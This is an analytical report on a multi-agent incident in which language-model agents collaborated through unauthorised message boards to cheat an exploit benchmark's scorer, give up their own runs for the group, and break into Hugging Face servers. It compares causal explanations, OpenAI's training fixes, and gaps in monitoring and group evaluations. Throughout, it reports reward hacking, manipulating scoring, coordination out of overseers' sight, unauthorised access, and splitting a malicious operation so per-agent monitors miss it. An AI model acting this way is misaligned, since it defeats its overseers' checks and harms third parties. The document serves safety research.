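| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that wants immediate profit | 10% |
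| One agent with more data about its rival than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a simpler learning program | 2% or 8%, depending on whether the program kept learning |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |

It was harder for agents to keep prices high when they had different goals, information or learning methods. Differences in model size had little effect because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one. Adding sellers eventually lowered prices, though not at first. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11% with four and 3% with five.

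These results may not carry over to agents that face a common obstacle. Collusion among sellers is fragile because each seller can profit by undercutting the others. The July agents had no such temptation, and a larger group only made each discovery more useful. About 5% of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol instead of HPIM, and this minority still joined the same projects as the rest. Both models came from OpenAI, so the group was not very mixed, but having two models on the board didn't prevent cooperation.

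The AI Village, a long-running public experiment, is much more varied. It has 27 agents, each running on a different model, with internet access and a group chat. When its operators gave them a goal to maximise over the summer of 2026, many of the agents reasoned about how to manipulate the scoring. Sometimes they corrected themselves or one another. Once, a DeepSeek agent tried to get a Gemini agent to accept a made-up measure of performance, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along.

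GPT-5.5 proposed an inadequate plan for training a leader for the group, and Claude Opus 4.7 immediately agreed and expanded it. In a chess tournament that the agents organised, only the Claude models refused to let a chess program play for them. In a group of different models, some agents can therefore object to cheating without stopping the others from cheating.

This is weak evidence that mixing models helps. The operators picked these examples while looking for parallels with the July incident, and they don't report how often agents corrected one another or let cheating pass. They also have no comparable group of copies of one model. They suggest only that it would be worth testing whether mixing models makes a group more resistant to some kinds of cheating.

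The DeepMind experiment shows that agents can disagree even when they run on the same model. According to tbreak, all 100 agents shared the same weights and core instructions, though they had different mathematical personas. Some still cheated while others blew the whistle. A more varied group might have produced more whistleblowers, but those whistleblowers would still have needed a way to get a fake proof rejected.

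## Which explanation fits the July 2026 behaviour best?

The DeepMind agents all ran on the same weights, but this wasn't enough to make them loyal to one another. The July agents were much more willing to work for one another, even though the scorer graded each one individually. OpenAI and outside commentators have offered several explanations, and more than one may be right.

Four observations help separate the explanations. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried tripwires soon after 49903 proposed the idea, apparently without anyone asking them individually. KAM1196A and EARLY[big] decided to go ahead only after other agents pressed them. 49903 refused to risk its own score. Some agents helped the group even though they had already solved their own tasks.

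Cotra said of this last group, in an interview with Patel, that some agents had solved their tasks legitimately, so they had no reason to think they were poisoned, but still found the message board and helped. One of them helped confirm that the flags the group had worked out were correct. This may have been V8SAME, which, according to Wijk and colleagues, extracted the real flag from its target and posted on the board that it matched. An agent that already has its answer loses little by helping, so this isn't self-sacrifice. It is also hard to explain as an exchange, because the agent no longer needed anything from the others.

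### What is known about HPIM's training

In its technical report, OpenAI describes HPIM as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and "trained to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration", among other capabilities. OpenAI trains its most capable models to communicate through an official collaboration tool, which lets them give parts of a task to a small number of subagents. In the report's alignment section, OpenAI doesn't explain how it rewards the subagents. They might receive the lead agent's reward, a reward for their own part, or no reward.

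Wijk and colleagues understand that HPIM was not trained simply to comply with requests, nor built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. Their terms did not let them investigate causes in training, and OpenAI removed some of what they had written about how it trained and used the model. One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents treated requests on the board as instructions, but the team couldn't pursue this.

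Outsiders have inferred that HPIM learned from a shared reward, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, finds public evidence only of subagent training, though he expects developers to adopt more complex kinds of training.

People who make the inference point out that OpenAI used team rewards for OpenAI Five and hide-and-seek, and that in an older project, in which agents invented a simple language, each agent received the sum of everyone's rewards. They also point out that Anthropic's models cooperated much less smoothly in Anthropic's experiments, which suggests that capable models don't automatically cooperate well.

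Neither argument is strong. The older systems weren't language models, and OpenAI may reward its current ones differently. Anthropic's agents had different tasks, and Anthropic hasn't said how it trained them either. Its agents have also coordinated without permission. Anderson describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs.

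Sceptics reply that developers usually reward a language model based on whether its own answer is correct. Subagent training wouldn't settle the matter even if subagents received the lead agent's reward, because a subagent normally has no separate score to give up.

### If HPIM did learn from a shared reward

If OpenAI trained HPIM in teams where each member had its own answer to submit but was rewarded with the team's total score, agents that dropped hopeless work to help the others would often have earned more. In July, the model might have repeated what had worked in training, even though helping no longer raised its own score.

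This would explain why some agents took risks unasked and some helped after solving their own tasks. It would also explain why agents were so excited to find one another, since in team training a task too hard for one agent might have become possible when others were present.

If a shared reward is the explanation, an agent's willingness to sacrifice itself should rise with its estimate of how much the group would gain relative to what the agent would lose. A request should matter only because it tells the agent about an opportunity, so repeating it more forcefully shouldn't make a difference unless it adds information.

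49903's refusal is evidence that the reward was not fully shared. By its own rough figures, the tripwire would have reduced its expected passes by about 0.15 on balance. Suppose again that a useful discovery would have raised 300 other agents' chances of passing by 20 percentage points each, which adds up to 60 expected passes. An agent that valued everyone's passes equally, as a pure team reward would teach it to, should have taken the risk if it thought the chance of such a discovery was above 1 in 400.

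The result is very different if only half of each agent's reward came from the team's average. In a group of 301, each agent's own pass would then count about 302 times as much as another agent's, and the same discovery would be worth the risk only if it was more than about 75% likely. Agent 49903's decision therefore fits a partly shared reward quite well. It is some evidence against a fully shared one, unless the agent thought the group had almost nothing to learn.

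### OpenAI's own diagnosis

OpenAI names four patterns that contributed to the incident: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Its evidence is strongest for the first three because it could search its training records for them.

In the records, an agent would leave a note in some shared system, often as a memory aid for itself. Another agent would find the note, infer that it wasn't alone and use the same system to collaborate. The communication may have started this way, and OpenAI says that training then reinforced the behaviour. HPIM may also have practised with the boards of May and June, which were in use during its training.

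OpenAI's wording is narrower than some accounts of it suggest. In the technical report, OpenAI says it believes agents began using improvised channels because of "generalization from training with the multi-agent collaboration tool". It adds that collaboration is "beneficial" in that training, but doesn't say whether it improved the team's score, the individual agent's score or both. The passage is about why agents contacted one another and doesn't mention self-sacrifice or a shared reward.

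Anderson goes further and writes that OpenAI believes subagent training played an important role in making agents defer to one another. OpenAI lists this deference as a problem and says that agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents", but it does not attribute the deference to subagent training in either of its August publications. Anderson may have relied on OpenAI's conference talk earlier that month.

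Such habits can explain why agents shared information, even if OpenAI scored them separately in training. OpenAI gives an invented example, which it considers highly representative, of an agent posting its answer to question 12 and asking for the answer to question 19. If another agent replies and the first one passes, training strengthens what the first agent did in that run, including giving away an answer. Separately scored agents could therefore learn to share answers as part of asking for help.

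The agents couldn't learn to give up their runs in the same way, because a failed run earns no reward, so training doesn't reinforce what the agent did in it. Persistence doesn't explain why they gave up their runs either, since a persistent agent should be reluctant to end its run unless its persistence has shifted to the group's project.

OpenAI's account predicts that agents will look for help, and so start to cooperate, most often when their tasks are very hard and they have a lot of time, which is what OpenAI found. It also fits 49903, which cooperated with others as long as this didn't threaten its score. However, unauthorised communication didn't become more common overall during the training run that OpenAI studied. Only the more serious kinds increased, so training may have changed what agents did with a channel more than how often they looked for one.

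### If agents were following instructions

If a lead agent divides a task well, a subagent that does what it is told will usually contribute to a good result, even if it doesn't know why its part matters. Training could therefore teach a model to follow instructions it finds in its surroundings, whether or not it understands what they are for.

Some commentators compare the July agents to ants, which follow chemical trails left by other ants without working out what is good for the colony. Parasitic beetles and other species of ant can exploit this by imitating the signals. On this view, the agents didn't have to weigh their own reward against the group's. They received what looked like an assignment and carried it out.

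If this explanation is right, sacrifices should follow requests and become more frequent as requests become more direct. The size of the benefit to the group should matter much less. Agents should also obey an instruction to stop as readily as one to go ahead.

The records contain evidence that agents influenced one another, as well as evidence for a shared reward. KAM1196A wrote that it "should obey collective", and an agent with doubts about attacking real servers carried on after another agent posted "GO". When JAN183411 told the group to hold back while it prepared to copy a dataset, another agent reasoned, "Need respect JAN hold." But apparently no one had to recruit the first tripwires, and Wijk and colleagues report that agents described some of the acts that put them at risk as altruistic.

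The message to KAM1196A doesn't show which explanation fits better, because it contained both a request ("please honor commit") and an estimate of the benefit ("saves hundreds"). KAM1196A's reasoning also included both, mentioning obedience when it first made the promise and the "expected aggregate" when it decided to keep the promise.

The biggest problem with obedience as an explanation is that the agents disobeyed their original instructions. The explanation has to account for why they followed other agents instead of the people who set the task.

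HPIM may have learned to treat these two sources differently. Training had sometimes rewarded it for getting around a task's limits, while following instructions from other agents may usually have led to success. More recent messages may also have influenced the agents more than the original instructions, which they had read long before. Both are plausible, but they make the explanation more complicated than "agents do what they are told".

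After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model compromised infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before anything else). This supports the idea that the agents were sensitive to what they were told, but OpenAI changed the software as well as the instructions, and the test didn't measure self-sacrifice.

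### If agents were helping themselves

The July agents didn't need to care about one another to cooperate. A general way past the scorer would have helped every agent that had an impossible task, including the one that found it. OpenAI says the agents had "powerful incentives to communicate", because the board let them save their notes, build on one another's discoveries and combine their computing budgets.

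Agents may also have hoped for something in return. Some offered their expertise in exchange for help. PHASEONE[big] asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes and promised to give credit and collaborate. Another agent considered helping a peer and noted that its own task wouldn't benefit, but added, "Yet collective may yield generic route if someone frees time." It may have been acting generously, or it may have hoped that the group might later find something it could use.

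An even simpler version is that the agents were trying very hard to finish their tasks, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. A commenter suggests this on a Planned Obsolescence post in which one of METR's investigators gives her personal view of the incident.

Self-interest predicts that agents will help when they expect to benefit and protect themselves when they don't. It easily explains 49903's refusal and why so many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. It does much worse with tripwires, which produced results only after the agent that set them had finished. An agent couldn't expect a useful favour in return if it had only a few turns left or had already solved its task.

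Under KAM1196A's own theory, it also had little to gain from its experiment, because an easier target program wouldn't have hidden that KAM1196A had already seen the answer. Self-interest might still explain why KAM1196A resisted so little, since it thought it had almost nothing to lose.

Self-interest could still explain how the behaviour began if reciprocity is a habit. A model that had usually received help after giving it might keep helping even when its run was about to end. This is a reasonable suggestion, but self-interest would then be the origin of the habit and no longer the agent's reason for acting.

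### Swarms, copies and stories

Three other explanations concern how an agent saw itself and the agents around it. One is that an agent might have started to think of itself as a member of a group after reading messages addressed to a "swarm" or "collective". A model's idea of what it is can affect its behaviour, and an individual insect in a swarm is expendable, so this agent might have been more willing to sacrifice itself. It might also have written similar messages that influenced the next reader.

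This explanation predicts that agents who described themselves as part of a swarm would be more willing to give up their runs than agents in the same position who didn't. The description should also come before the sacrifice. If agents started using the word "swarm" only after they had begun to work together, it may just have described what they were doing.

The published examples don't settle the order. One agent wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." The agent uses the word, but it seems to be noticing that it has strayed from its task rather than declaring loyalty. "Swarm" is also an ordinary technical term. Docker, for example, has a tool by that name for managing groups of computers. Not every agent on the board behaved like a member, either. OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

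Another explanation relies on the agents being copies of one model. If two copies in the same position are bound to choose alike, each can reason that helping makes the other more likely to help too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called a similar idea "superrationality" in the 1980s.

Suppose sharing a hint lowers a copy's own chance of passing by 5 percentage points and raises the other copy's by 20. Each copy gains 15 points if both share and nothing if neither does. Even a selfish copy should therefore share if it expects the other to make the same choice it does.

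This explanation fits the volunteers much less well. An agent that is almost out of budget can expect other copies in its position to volunteer too, but the benefit goes to copies with more time left, so the agent gets nothing back. It has a reason to volunteer only if it follows the rule it would have chosen before it knew which position it would be in.

For example, suppose one copy in ten ends up short of budget with a 2% chance of passing, and the rest have a 20% chance. If the copies short of budget give up their runs, the others' chance rises to 30%. A copy that can't yet tell whether it will be short of budget has an 18.2% chance of passing without this rule and a 27% chance with it. It should therefore choose the rule, even though it may have to give up its own run.

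None of the published reasoning from the five agents that faced this choice takes this form. KAM1196A added up the benefits to others, which doesn't require them to be copies or to choose as it did. When PHASEONE10841 welcomed an "exact duplicate", it meant an agent with the same task. In Anthropic's experiment, copies playing a prisoner's dilemma all stopped cooperating at once, so agents that choose alike can still choose badly.

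The remaining explanation is that the agents were imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, which includes stories of soldiers who die for their comrades and team members who keep their promises. A message board full of urgent appeals might lead a model to act like the people in those stories. This could explain why KAM1196A talked about fairness and its "gut".

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong discussion of METR's report, a reader compared the July agents to those in a short story called "The Terrarium". In both cases, agents use emotional language to press others into sacrificing themselves, and they target those with little budget left. The reader asked whether the July agents also showed dread as their budgets ran out. One of the investigators replied that excitement seemed common, but that they hadn't studied emotional language systematically.

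No one has shown that HPIM's training data contained this story. The story's author may have foreseen what agents with limited budgets would do. If imitation was important, a recruiter's style should matter a lot, and an appeal to honour should work better than the same request in an accountant's language. Rehm's simulated fishery provides some support for this prediction, since short notes about duty greatly changed how models voted on their own removal.

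But human writing also contains deserters, cowards and people who sensibly refuse to die for a bad plan, so after the fact this explanation can fit almost anything an agent does. It also applies to every large language model, so it can't explain by itself why HPIM would behave differently from others. It explains the words the agents used more convincingly than it explains why they used them to form a group.

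### How the explanations compare

| Explanation | Unasked risks for the group | Sacrifice under pressure | 49903's refusal | Help after solving a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | Expected | Expected if the group gains enough | Expected if the reward was only partly shared or the group had little to gain | Expected |
| OpenAI's account | Not explained | Partly explained by trust in other agents | Expected | Expected from a habit of collaborating |
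| Obedience | Not expected | Expected | Possible, as nobody is known to have pressed it | Expected only on request |
| Self-interest | Possible only if the run seemed worthless | Possible only if the run seemed worthless | Expected | Not expected |
| Swarm identity | Expected | Expected | Not expected | Expected |
| Copies choosing alike | Possible under a rule chosen in advance | Possible under a rule chosen in advance | Possible | Possible under a rule chosen in advance |
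| Human writing | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

OpenAI's account best explains how the group formed, because it is the only one based on records of what happened in training. It doesn't fully explain the sacrifices. The simplest addition is that many agents thought their runs were worthless and were inclined to do what other agents asked. Together, these explain KAM1196A and EARLY[big] without assuming a shared reward. They are also consistent with the behaviour of 49903, which had more to lose and apparently wasn't being pressed by any other agent.

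A partly shared reward fits all four observations and may well have contributed. The best evidence for it is that some agents took risks unasked or helped after solving their tasks. But ordinary helpfulness could produce the same behaviour when helping takes little effort, as it did in *The Helpful Agent Problem*. The July agents that helped unasked had either nearly finished or already had their answer, so they too gave up little.

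The agents on the board may also have been unusually easy to influence. Anderson points out that they were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have given them a justification for something they were inclined to do anyway.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the main explanations. Researchers would tell an agent about a risky test that could help either 3 other agents or 300. In half the cases, another agent would ask it to run the test, and in the rest it would only learn that the test was possible. The number helped should strongly affect the agent's decision if a shared reward had shaped it, while the request should matter more if it was mainly obedient. The researchers could also vary whether the other agents were copies of it, or replace "swarm" with a neutral word.

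OpenAI could still run this on HPIM, because it moved the model's weights to restricted storage and didn't say it had deleted them. It could also disclose how it divided the reward in multi-agent training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to investigate what drove agents in the most serious incidents and how those motives arose from training and deployment. Ideally, independent researchers would lead the work or at least review it. METR proposed this in late July, around the time it agreed to an investigation that left out the training.

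### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI has based its remedies on its own diagnosis. In its August announcement, OpenAI describes three main changes to how it trains agents:

- It is expanding its use of graders that look at how an agent completed a task. These reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely.
- It is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including messages from other agents.
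- It is developing long tasks in which an agent has to stay within its original permissions even after it finds exposed credentials or meets "persuasive peers".

The technical report adds several broader measures. OpenAI plans to include more material about unauthorised access and harm to third parties in the earliest stage of training, to use reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour throughout reinforcement learning, and to set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run. It will also test models that it uses only internally, including those that help to train other models.

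The change to broken tasks could reduce self-sacrifice, even though OpenAI doesn't present it that way. An agent with an impossible task in July believed it had almost no chance of success. If it could earn a good score by correctly reporting that the task was impossible, it would lose more by crashing its run for the group. This depends on the grader knowing which tasks are impossible. ExploitGym's developers have only an estimate, so a grader might also reward agents for abandoning tasks that are merely hard.

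Training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions addresses obedience, but it would do less about behaviour learned from a shared reward, because an agent that volunteers isn't following an instruction. None of the announced changes concerns how OpenAI divides reward within a team. If shared reward did contribute, OpenAI might also need to train agents on tasks where they can communicate but are scored separately.

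Anderson warns that if bad behaviour still leads to high reward, adding a grader may teach agents to do it less visibly or to hide it together. Anderson also warns that training agents to resist manipulation can have side effects. After Anthropic trained Claude in this way and on business tasks, the model lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic removed the training for Claude Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

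OpenAI said in August that it was already building many of its advances into its next generation of models, but its announcement included no comparison of models with and without the new training. The hundredfold reduction came from changing a model's software and instructions, so it doesn't provide that comparison. To show that the training works, OpenAI would have to give both versions of a model the same impossible tasks, the same software and the same messages from other agents.

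### What current evaluations miss

A model can pass every test alone and still behave differently in a group. Anderson argues that current evaluations barely measure this. He reviewed the system cards that developers publish with new models and found only one evaluation with more than one agent, Vending Bench Arena, apart from some basic tests of group ability for Claude Opus 5.

Tests of single agents could in principle reveal the same willingness to cheat, but they can't show how a group would develop, what its members could do together or how a bad idea would spread among them. In July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others could use it within hours. A test of any one of those agents would have measured only what it could discover alone.

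Monitoring has a similar gap, because it usually examines one agent's actions at a time. Anderson gives the example of a hacking group that used Claude for espionage in 2025. The group had Claude divide the operation into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to other copies. Each copy could see only its own part, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the whole operation.

Anderson also thinks that developers underestimate how often copies of a model will fail together. Many safety arguments depend on evidence that a model has no hidden goal it pursues in every situation, but the July agents didn't need such a goal to fail together. They had similar tasks, read the same messages and went wrong in the same way at about the same time. He recommends using a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from another family, since a copy might accept the same bad argument.

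He wrote this before he could read METR's findings. He said there was no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group, but on the same day OpenAI published its examples of agents blocking data transfers. His point about evaluations doesn't depend on that claim. An evaluation of groups would also have to count agents that try to stop the group, and find out whether they can change what the others do.
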